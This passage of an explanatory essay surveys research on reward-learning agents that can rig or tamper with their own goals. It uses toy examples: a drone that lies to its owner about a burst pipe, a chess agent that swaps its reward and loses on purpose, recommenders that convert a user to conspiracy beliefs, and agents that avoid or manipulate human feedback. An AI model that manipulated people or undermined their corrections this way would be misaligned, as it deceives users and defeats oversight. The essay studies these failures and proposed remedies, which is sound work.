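The outer sum runs over possible future histories h, and the inner sum over candidate utility functions U. The agent gives more weight to futures that the action makes likely, and it scores each future with the utility functions it would believe in if that future happened.

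The agent can influence P(U | h) because the history h includes its own actions. An action can therefore raise the total either by leading to a good outcome or by leading to a history that makes a utility function that is easy to satisfy look like the right one.

The post introduces the design with a drone that brings its owner a sandwich, either at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to the two places. A delivery at home is worth 1, and a delivery at work is worth 0.6 because the flight is longer. If the drone finds out where she is and goes there, the expected value is 0.8. But it could also phone her first and tell her that a pipe has burst in her kitchen. She would then be at home, so the drone's rule would put all the weight on the utility function for home deliveries, and the plan would be worth 1.

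The drone's information is accurate. Its owner really is at home when the sandwich arrives, just as the man in Hibbard's drawing really is satisfied after the surgery. The problem is the rule for P(U | h), which lets the goal depend on where the owner ends up. If the goal depended on where she was before the drone took off, the phone call could not change it.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn their values have a reason to steer the learning, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) published a more general theory in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, which studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Designers usually separate these stages so that the agent can't influence the feedback while people are giving it. Combining them lets people correct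 the reward function as the agent discovers ways to exploit it, but it also makes the feedback something the agent can optimize.

They mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters the right one. The algorithm has a reason to tell the user the password.

### A child asks for career advice

In this theory, a learning process is a rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability after every complete history. A reward function scores the whole history, as a utility function does. The theory also uses the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an agent that considers two reward functions equally likely to be right acts on an average that gives each a weight of one half.

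Armstrong and colleagues define three terms:

- A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the average reward function that it expects to end up with.
- It is unriggable if that average is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history.
- It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but cannot change it.

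Written as an equation, an uninfluenceable process has the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the environments μ that the agent considers possible. The history tells the agent which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines which reward function R is right. This is ordinary learning from evidence. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because choosing how to look for a fact does not change the fact.

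The main example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles which career is right. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career, while becoming a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is, because banking yields rewards more easily. The learning rule stays the same, but the kind of learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

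| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Value of asking mother / father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 / 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 / 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | 10 / 1 | Riggable |

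When the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. But when the child knows that they disagree, asking reveals nothing new, because choosing which parent to ask already determines the career.

In the middle case, asking either parent gives the same chance of each career, so the child cannot make either career more likely on average by choosing whom to ask. But no fact about the family determines the right career. Suppose that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor." A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career in this family, so it must be. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father, the right career must be medicine. Both can't be true, so the choice of parent must determine the right career, at least in families where the parents differ.

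The middle case also depends on an exact balance. If the mother had a 51 percent chance of saying "banker" and the father had a 50 percent chance, the child would gain 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 by asking her instead of him. This incentive is small, but it grows with the difference in value between the goals. If banking were worth 1,000, the child would gain about 10 from the same one-point gap.

### An unriggable process can still reverse the goal

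Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show that being unriggable is not enough. A coin flip determines which side the agent plays. On heads, the agent plays white and earns 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and earns 1 if white does not win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

With or without the swap, the agent has a one-half chance of ending up with the reward function that favors white, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent always has the reward function that favors its opponent. Losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps and then deliberately loses. Against an equally good opponent, and ignoring draws, this raises its expected reward from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

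Being unriggable restricts how often the agent ends up with each goal but not which goal it has in which circumstances, and only the latter matters in the chess game.

According to their theorem linking the two properties, every unriggable process nevertheless has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The counterpart predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every history, so it leads to the same optimal behavior. It may need a larger set of possible environments and some odd reward functions.

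For the child in the middle row of the table, the counterpart looks like this. If both parents would say "banker," the right reward function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. If both would say "doctor," it is the other way around. If they would disagree, it is half of each. Now suppose the mother says "banker." The father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the child averages the two possibilities:

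½(1.5B − 0.5D) + ½(0.5B + 0.5D) = B

The child then acts on the banker function, as before. The child is now learning facts, but about goals that neither parent would have proposed. In a family of two would-be bankers, the doctor function even counts against the child.

The same construction works for the chess game, but only if the set of environments includes worlds where the coin would land heads with the swap and tails without it. In effect, the agent must treat the coin with the swap and the coin without it as two separate coins. It still swaps and loses on purpose, because the counterpart leads to the same behavior. The theorem helps identify which processes can be described as learning about the world, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns what anybody wanted it to learn.

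### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable processes have a further defect. Armstrong and colleagues change the third version of the career example, where the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor," by adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The banker function gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father. The doctor function gives 0 and 1, so asking the father is better under both functions.

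The child still asks the mother, because that leads to the banker function and a reward of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a reward of 1. It compares these numbers even though they come from different reward functions. It would accept any penalty below 9 to get the easier goal.

They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never picks a policy that is certain to do worse than some other policy under every candidate goal. They also prove a kind of converse for riggable processes. A riggable process may do no visible harm with its current goals, but it is always possible to substitute other goals, while keeping the structure of the process, so that the optimal agent does pick such a policy. The child's process was already riggable in the original example, where the child lost nothing by asking the mother, and adding a penalty for asking only made the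 damage obvious.

Riggability could be hard to detect from an agent's behavior. An agent that maximizes the expected value of whatever reward function it ends up with behaves exactly like an agent with one fixed reward function, which scores each history by the goals the first agent would hold at the end of it. Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from this combined function whether the learning process behind it was riggable, so they judge the process rather than the agent's behavior. This is a problem for anyone testing a finished system, because testers usually have only its behavior to examine.

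### What people would have said

The remedy they propose uses a counterfactual, that is, a question about what would have happened under other circumstances. They explain it with three instructions about a reward function that somebody writes down and puts in an envelope:

- If the agent must maximize what somebody wrote an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable.
- If it must maximize what the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the note itself.
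- If it must maximize what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write a note, but its own note tells it nothing about what the other one would have been.

The first two instructions correspond to the choices in Hibbard's dilemma. A note from an hour ago fixes the judges at one date, and a note from an hour in the future lets later people judge, including any changes the agent has made to them. The third instruction uses a judge Hibbard did not consider, the person who would have existed without the agent. The agent cannot change her because it never existed in her world, but she can still change her mind over the years, so her values needn't go out of date like those of judges fixed at one date.

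Designers can apply the same idea to any learning process. They choose a default policy, such as doing nothing or going straight to a particular person and asking them. For each possible environment, they work out which histories the default policy would produce and which reward functions the original process would learn from them. The agent then treats the result as the right goal in that environment, whatever policy it actually follows.

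Armstrong and colleagues also describe a purely algebraic repair, which adjusts the reward functions after each action so that their average stays the same. Suppose a household assistant can continue cleaning, its default, or ask its owner whether she would prefer cleaning or gardening. The two answers are equally likely, so asking would move the average away from cleaning. To offset this, the repair gives the assistant 1.5 times the cleaning function minus 0.5 times the gardening function if she answers "cleaning," and half of each function if she answers "gardening."

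The averages now balance, since the mean of the two results is exactly the cleaning function, so the process is unriggable. But the assistant serves the owner badly. When she asks for a garden, it gives that request only partial weight, and when she asks for cleaning, it treats gardening as something to avoid.

### The career choice on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested standard and counterfactual agents in a four-by-three grid. From the agent's starting square, the money is one step north, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. The agent asks a parent by walking onto that parent's square, and the first answer determines its reward function. The banker function gives 10 for the money, and the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Until the agent asks someone, it acts on the average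 of the two functions.

Armstrong and colleagues trained the agents with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Krueger and colleagues also used, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The agents took a random action a tenth of the time, and each episode lasted at most ten steps.

The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into a wall, so the right career for this agent is whatever the mother would say. The experiment treats her answer as correct for the standard agent too, in order to compare the value that agent assigns to its own behavior with the value it achieves.

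| What the agents believe | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reward function | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker," the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
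| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four turns on a question whose answer it can already predict. Its rule counts only answers it has heard, so it has to walk to the mother and back before the money is worth the full 10. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, which is better under both reward functions, so the standard agent is certain to do worse by asking first.

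In the second row, the standard agent can again predict the answer, but this time it avoids asking. As long as it asks nobody, half its weight stays on the banker function, so it values taking the money at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked, it would have to settle for the stethoscope. The money is worth nothing according to the parents' unanimous answer, so the agent actually scores −0.1, the cost of its one step.

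The third row covers the unriggable but influenceable case. The father is closer, so the standard agent asks him. By its own measure, it gets 9.7 half the time and 0.7 the other half, an average of 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, it fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3 by the mother's answer. Its true average is ½ × 5.2 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks further, and its expected and true averages are both 5.0.

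The figure of 2.45 depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer were the right one, the standard agent would really get its 5.2, and the counterfactual agent would get ½ × 5.0 + ½ × (−0.5) = 2.25. The result shows that the standard agent chooses its adviser by walking distance, while the counterfactual agent follows the adviser its designers chose, even if they chose badly. It doesn't show that counterfactual agents find the truth.

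These are very small experiments. The designers programmed the agents with the rule for changing goals, and neither parent can be persuaded, so the results provide little evidence about whether a trained system would discover how to manipulate a real person. They do show that an agent can learn to avoid a question by trial and error, without planning or understanding anybody.

### Feedback as information

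Everitt and Hutter used causal diagrams to reach similar remedies. Everitt and colleagues use "feedback tampering" to mean interfering with the user's preferences or with the way she updates the agent's reward function. An agent might stop her from giving feedback so that it can keep exploiting a mistake in the function, or manipulate her into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting her.

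In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. An agent may have an incentive to change something on a path from one of its actions to its reward. If an agent learns its reward function from a user, one such path runs through her feedback, because the agent's actions affect what she says, which in turn affects how much reward later states bring.

The remedies remove this path, so the feedback can affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions. Because the feedback can then help the agent only by informing those decisions, the agent has a reason to make it more informative but no reason to make it more favorable.

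Everitt and colleagues describe two designs with this feature. In uninfluenceable reward modeling, which they also call direct learning, the reward depends on what the user intends, and the agent treats everything she says as evidence of that intent. In their world of rocks and diamonds, such an agent visits the user as soon as it can, provided it knows her corrections are trustworthy. It would ignore a source it knew to be unreliable.

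At one point they describe an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output stays the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues call this weaker property unriggable, and the chess player example shows why the distinction matters. Both designs are uninfluenceable in the stricter sense.

The weak point of direct learning is that the designers must specify how the user's words relate to her intentions. The agent never observes her intentions, so it can't check that relation against data. Designers often assume that she pursues her goal more or less rationally, but a user whom the agent has manipulated may not.

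Suppose the household assistant thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its owner doesn't mind the mess. It assumes that she would say "the mess is fine" with probability 0.9 if she doesn't mind and 0.1 if she does, regardless of what it says to her. If it happens to talk her into saying it's fine, it will raise its estimate to 0.18/0.26, or about 69 percent. It will have misled itself by accident, because it expected talking to make no difference to her answer and so had no reason to plan the conversation.

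The incentive returns if the assistant learns to predict her answers but still interprets them in the old way. Suppose it discovers that after a long talk she says "fine" nine times out of ten, whatever she really thinks. It can now expect a talk to raise its estimate from 20 percent to about 63 percent on average, so the process has become riggable. To prevent this, a designer would have to tell the assistant how much to discount what people say after each kind of persuasion, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

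Counterfactual reward modeling avoids that difficulty. The diagram contains two copies of the world. In the first, the agent acts as it likes, and in the second, it follows a fixed policy that the designers consider safe. The agent is rewarded for what happens in the first copy according to the reward function that people would have given it in the second. It has to predict how people would respond to the safe policy, but it doesn't need a theory of what they really intend. It can learn to make this prediction from experience as long as people's responses are caused in the same way in both copies. In the world of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that she would then have corrected its reward function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

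Both designs let the agent plan for corrections before they arrive, which an agent that ignores coming changes can't do.

Neither design limits how the agent gets its information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about her preferences. Like their results for current-reward-function optimization, these results also assume that the feedback affects the world only through the agent, which is rarely true of what people say they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a hindrance that an agent has a reason to reduce, still cites current-reward optimization and counterfactual evaluation as design conditions that remove the incentive to tamper.

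### Deciding everything in advance

Armstrong and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that an unriggable learning process needs a great deal of careful work before anyone turns the agent on. A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

The reason is that an unriggable process needs the exact balance in the career example. Suppose the owner may tell her assistant at any time to start taking instructions from her husband. Whether she does will depend on how the last few weeks have gone, which depends on what the assistant did. The process would stay unriggable only if every course of action the assistant could take led to the same average goal. Nobody could arrange that for a real family. Yet most designers would want to keep the ability to step in and change the rules, especially with a system they don't fully understand.

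The designers' advance work includes defining the terms. If the agent is supposed to ask a parent, they have to specify what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols in a machine come to refer to things in the world. Armstrong and colleagues leave it aside. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about a similar problem in 2006.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the assistant teaches its owner about gardens, and she then asks for one. If the safe policy was to do nothing, she would never have made the request, so the assistant goes on cleaning. The more it affects her life, the less her actual wishes count. After ten years, it would be acting on a prediction of what she would want if she had never had an assistant,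 and nobody could check whether that prediction was correct.

As a possible compromise, Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. How much rigging is tolerable would depend on the goals, since the agent can gain a lot from a small shift toward a much easier goal. The chess game also shows that even a perfect balance would not be enough.

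Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two designs in an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will ever change that process, so it has no reason to prevent a change. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace it with a rule that keeps the agent's current reward function. This lets people intervene even if they haven't specified everything correctly. Like other agents that ignore coming changes, this agent would not protect itself from accidental damage.

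All of these designs assume there is a definite goal for the agent to find. That is reasonable in the world of rocks and diamonds, because the user knew what she wanted before the agent arrived. But an owner who has never thought about gardens has no settled view of them for the assistant to discover, and the way the assistant raises the subject may help shape the view she forms.

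## A user whose preferences change: eight objectives compared

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what a system should do when its user has no single settled goal. In their first example, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or break her earlier instruction. An assistant trained to maximize her later satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and is content.

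Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem. An ordinary one consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The extended version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state. This covers anything in her that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the rule for change becomes

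T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. The same event can therefore have as many scores as there are states of mind the person could be in. Hibbard's three-argument utility function separates the judge from the event in a similar way.

A designer could instead include θ in the state of the world and use one reward function that depends on it, but would still have to specify whether the person before the event, the person after it or somebody else supplies the score.

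A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is in some other state of mind. The situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach, because which policy is best then depends on which θ is used to evaluate it.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if its actions change the probabilities of the different courses her states of mind could take, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy does so. This definition includes side effects as well as deliberate steering.

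### Bob and the conspiracy content

At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Seeing the content makes him a conspiracy theorist, and a step without it returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on his current state.

| Who scores the step | System does nothing | System shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

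Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even at steps when he would have become a believer. Converted Bob always wants it, even at steps when he would have stopped believing. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose that the system's reward at each step is Bob's own score at that step, much as a recommender might earn reward for each click. Influencing him at every one of H steps yields

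−100 + 100(H − 1)

because natural Bob scores the first step and converted Bob scores the rest. Doing nothing yields 10H. With two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. With three steps, influence earns 100 against 30, and with a hundred steps it earns 9,800 against 1,000. The optimal policy therefore converts Bob whenever there are at least three steps. Natural Bob would score those hundred steps at −10,000.

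Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple deterministic worlds in which the person can change once and cannot change back. Over a long enough run, this objective favors the change if her average reward afterward is higher than the best average she could have without it.

A defender of the objective could reply that if converted Bob really gets 100 a step, converting him does him good, and that if natural Bob dreaded conversion so much, he should have scored it lower. With a score of −10,000 instead of −100, he would be safe from conversion in any run of up to 112 steps. But converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and this escalation could continue forever.

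Adding up the scores also assumes that scores given in different states of mind are on the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person in her original state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In both states she prefers, by 5 points, that the system leave her alone. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. Influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system overrides a preference she holds in both states because she scores both options higher once influenced.

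### Letting the first Bob decide

If Bob's initial self scores every step, the system preserves the preferences he started with. It leaves natural Bob alone, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it keeps showing him conspiracy content and converts him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. As with Hibbard's scheduled updates, retraining the system on Bob's current preferences may not help if it has kept him converted.

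Hibbard's rule, under which people living at one date judge every future, has the same structure. If the system replans at every step using the person's current reward function, the objective becomes essentially Everitt and colleagues' design for an agent that ignores later changes to its goal.

Personalization can cause a similar problem. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a personalized assistant optimizes for the preferences it currently infers and so fails to account for later changes in the user or in society. The paper also applies the problem to whole populations, whose values change through cultural drift, new generations and sudden changes in conditions.

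Carroll and colleagues describe a variant of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which both ways of choosing the judge lead a robot to get in a person's way. Each soup needs three onions in the pot and one plate carried to the counter. The reward includes both the game's score and the person's enjoyment of these jobs, and doing a job makes him like it more.

If the user scores each step by his preferences at that step, the robot gains by blocking the plates until he starts delivering onions, because each soup gives him three onion deliveries to enjoy and only one plate delivery. If his initial preferences score every step and he starts out caring only about plates, the robot gains by keeping him away from the onions. Delivering even one could give him a taste for the job and change how he plays, and the household assistant has the same reason to keep its owner out of the garden.

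Scoring by the initial self can also lead a system to change the person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and score every further step of that life at −10. He can't achieve his ambition without being changed, so by his original values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there.

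### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table also refers to their clickbait example, in which misleading headlines please a reader at first but then leave him disillusioned with the recommendations.

| Objective | Whose judgment it uses | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Changes that raise her later scores | Converts Bob if there are three or more steps |
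| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Any change that makes her approve of what happened | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Changes that serve her first goals | Keeps a converted Bob converted and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have been at each step if the system had done nothing | Changes that serve the goals of that unassisted person | Keeps serving clickbait and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
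| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided that her states of mind follow their natural course | None | Rules out teaching or therapy that would change how she judges |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, ignoring all later steps | Changes that pay off at once | Serves clickbait and keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers pick | Changes that serve that standard | Depends on picking the right standard |
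| ParetoUD | Every self that the person could become | Changes that no self scores below inaction | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Final reward gives the most freedom to manipulate, because it ignores the preferences of Bob's earlier selves. Showing Bob the content once scores 100, since he is already a believer when he looks back on it. Carroll and colleagues say this objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback.

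Natural shifts reward looks more promising because it lets a person's values develop, but it does badly in the clickbait example. Like the counterfactual agents of Armstrong and colleagues, a system with this objective relies on what people would have wanted without it. If the system had followed its default and served only ordinary news, the reader would never have become disillusioned with clickbait. The system therefore judges clickbait by the tastes of a reader who still enjoys it, and keeps serving it to the real reader, who now prefers news. Real-time reward does better here, although it converts Bob. Over a long run it recommends news until the last step, when disillusionment can no longer reduce its reward.

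Privileged reward can stand for many proposals, depending on the standard. One is Yudkowsky's 2004 suggestion that machines should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Privileged reward would be fine if designers had the right standard. But nobody can observe such an idealized person, and an ordinary standard, such as Derek's ambition, can lead the system to change the person who holds it.

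These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that readers may disagree with their verdicts. Each example shows that an objective can fail but not how often it would, and eight failures don't prove that a ninth objective would fail too. But Carroll and colleagues also make a more general argument.

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10, but when energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100. A nudge energizes her, and inaction leaves her tired. This example is identical to Bob's except for the names. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no objective that uses only the formal description can do both. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect tired Diana's wishes would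 see no conflict between the two cases.

One reply is that the content misleads Bob while exercise doesn't mislead Diana, and the model leaves out this relevant difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the two cases, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant, especially if people had to supply it as rewards.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which a system should follow, from changes it might ignore, and concludes that designers need to understand how a change came about. A later judgment that reflects careful thought should count, and the paper suggests reweighting people's feedback in such cases. For random variation, it suggests training methods that tolerate noise.

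Neither remedy would protect Bob by itself. His feedback is consistent after his conversion to conspiracy theories, so it isn't noise, and giving more weight to recent feedback would favor his new preferences. Someone would first have to classify the change as illegitimate.

### Influence that every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to permit good influence without defining which influence is good. It has two tests. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the UD in the name, if every reachable self expects at least as much from it as from inaction:

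EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total when R_θ scores every step of policy π. The policy must also be Pareto efficient among those that pass the first test, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest.

The objective does sometimes recommend action. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system can encourage either choice or do nothing. The undecided Taylor likes both careers equally, the future cook prefers cooking, and the future teacher prefers teaching. All three selves think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career, and it picks between them arbitrarily. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a voting rule might divide the gains among the selves more fairly.

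Bob's selves do not agree in this way. Each showing of the content gives natural Bob −100 instead of 10, a loss of 110. Converted Bob gains 200 from the same showing, but ParetoUD does not offset one self's loss with another's gain. The designers therefore don't have to put the scores on a common scale, but one self's loss is enough to rule out an option, as natural Bob's does for the content and tired Diana's does for the exercise.

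The vetoes multiply as a system becomes more persuasive. Suppose the household assistant can make its owner love mess. The person she would become prefers the dirty house that results from inaction, so cleaning fails the first test. That possible self has a veto even though she would exist only if the assistant created her. An assistant with no power to persuade would be free to clean. Designers could limit the veto to selves that people might reach by legitimate means, but they would then have to say which means are legitimate, and ParetoUD was meant to avoid that.

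Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always satisfies this objective, so in practice it would often lead to inaction. The first claim is too strong, because although inaction always passes the first test, it fails the second in Taylor's case, where both careers are better for every self. Their practical worry is still reasonable, since people's possible selves will seldom all agree. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction may be the only permitted policy in many domains, and suggest that designers in this position consider whether to build the system at all.

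### Poets, nudges and weighted selves

Philosophers disagree about whose judgment should count when a person changes. Derek's story is adapted from an example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit describes a present-aim theory, on which people should act on the aims they have now and give no special weight to aims they will have later. This theory corresponds roughly to initial reward. Under this theory, the ambitious Derek should become a poet because that respects what he cares about most.

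The objection is that Derek will also have present aims once he is an unhappy poet. If he can reconsider, the theory implies that he should become a poet and then quit as soon as he has. If an assistant holds him to his first aim, he stays miserable for a goal he no longer has. Parfit also describes a self-interest theory, under which people should do what will be best for them in the long run. That theory doesn't settle whether achieving his ambition or having a happier life would be best for Derek.

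Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise for people making their own decisions. As Carroll and colleagues summarize it, a person should maximize a weighted average of the utility functions of her different selves. In Bob's example, let w be the weight on natural Bob and 1 − w the weight on converted Bob. The two options are then worth the following amounts per step:

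- Showing the content: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w
- Doing nothing: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

With equal weights, the content is worth 0 and doing nothing is worth −45, so the system converts Bob. It leaves him unconverted only if natural Bob has more than about 65 percent of the weight. The result therefore depends on the weights, and Carroll and colleagues object that it is unclear how to set them in practice.

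They add that even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans if a person reconsiders them at every decision. Suppose that Bob always gives 80 percent of the weight to his current self. Natural Bob would choose to see no conspiracy content, but if a friend converted him, he would choose to see it all the time. The weights might also count the same thing twice, since Natural Bob's score of −100 may already reflect how much he cares about being a contented believer later.

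L. A. Paul was not convinced by Pettigrew's theory. She and others have argued that a decision that changes the self has no rational basis, because it also changes the values a person would use to judge it. An assistant still has to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

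Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge, which steers a person's choices, is legitimate if she judges afterward that she is better off. Bob's conversion meets that standard, since he is delighted with it. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge itself may have manipulated the person's judgment, and proposed that she should approve both before and after. ParetoUD extends his test from single nudges to whole policies, and from two selves to every self the person could become. Pettigrew's test is less strict in one respect, because it relies on what a person thinks after weighing all her selves' values. Tired Diana could therefore approve of the nudge if she gave enough weight to her energized self.

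### Constraints on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, which found that changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. Researchers made that change deliberately, so the experiment is evidence that a platform can influence its users, but not that a system would learn to do so for reward. Kanwal and Tran also cite psychological research showing that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that the wording of the question affects the answer.

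Their model divides a person's preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. It also tracks her beliefs separately from her preferences. The system estimates her true well-being over the whole interaction and tries to increase it, but may use only policies that meet certain constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, and propose five:

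- **Inner coherence:** the total conflict among the layers of her preferences stays below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences do not grow, on average.
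- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

The separate record of beliefs supplies some of what was missing from the examples of Bob and Diana. Epistemic integrity rules out the conspiracy content if it makes Bob's beliefs less accurate, but allows the trainer to nudge Diana as long as the nudge is honest. This is an improvement, though somebody has to decide what the evidence supports. The constraint also covers only factual errors, so an assistant could make its owner stop minding the mess without telling her anything false.

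A system can satisfy some of the other constraints by changing the person. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the final self is the judge and converted Bob endorses everything that happened to him. For inner coherence, consider Alice, whose craving for fast food conflicts with her concern for her health. An assistant can end the conflict either by helping her resist the craving or by getting her to stop caring about her health. The empowerment constraint loosens as the system becomes more certain of what she wants, so the system could loosen it by making her more predictable.

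Bounded influence is harder to get around because it measures how much the user has changed, not whether she approves. But it needs a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran say the right one depends on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose preferences come from addiction, since preserving her agency may require changing them.

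The formula for the total limit adds up the owner's distance from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change counts again at each step. Suppose the limit is 5 and a gardening lesson permanently moves her preferences by 0.1. That change uses up the limit after 50 steps. If the interaction lasts longer, the assistant must either withhold the lesson or later undo its effect. The formula also compares average preferences, so a policy that was equally likely to push her toward either of two opposite extremes could appear to have no influence.

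Kanwal and Tran present their model as a starting point and did not test it. They chose the five constraints themselves and say other sets are possible. Despite the name, the constraints are not preferences that the system learns from the person it serves. Designers could instead ask each person how she is willing to be changed. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible extension of their model, in which a reward function scores changes from one reward function to another. Natural Bob could then object directly to being converted, and Diana could welcome nudges in general even if she dislikes each one when it comes.

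But a system might influence these higher-order preferences too. Suppose the household assistant's owner objects to anyone changing what she cares about without asking her. The assistant could first persuade her that she worries too much about being influenced, and then talk her into not minding the mess. If her later self judges the change, she approves of both steps. If her original self judges it, the assistant gains nothing by persuading her, but she can never relax the rule, even for good reasons of her own. Hibbard's dilemma about values therefore applies to preferences about values as well, and would apply again to any further level of preferences.

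Higher-order preferences may still be worth using if they are harder to change than ordinary wants. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that abstract values are relatively persistent, though they add that preferences change in every layer. Others would also have more time to notice someone slowly weakening such a value.

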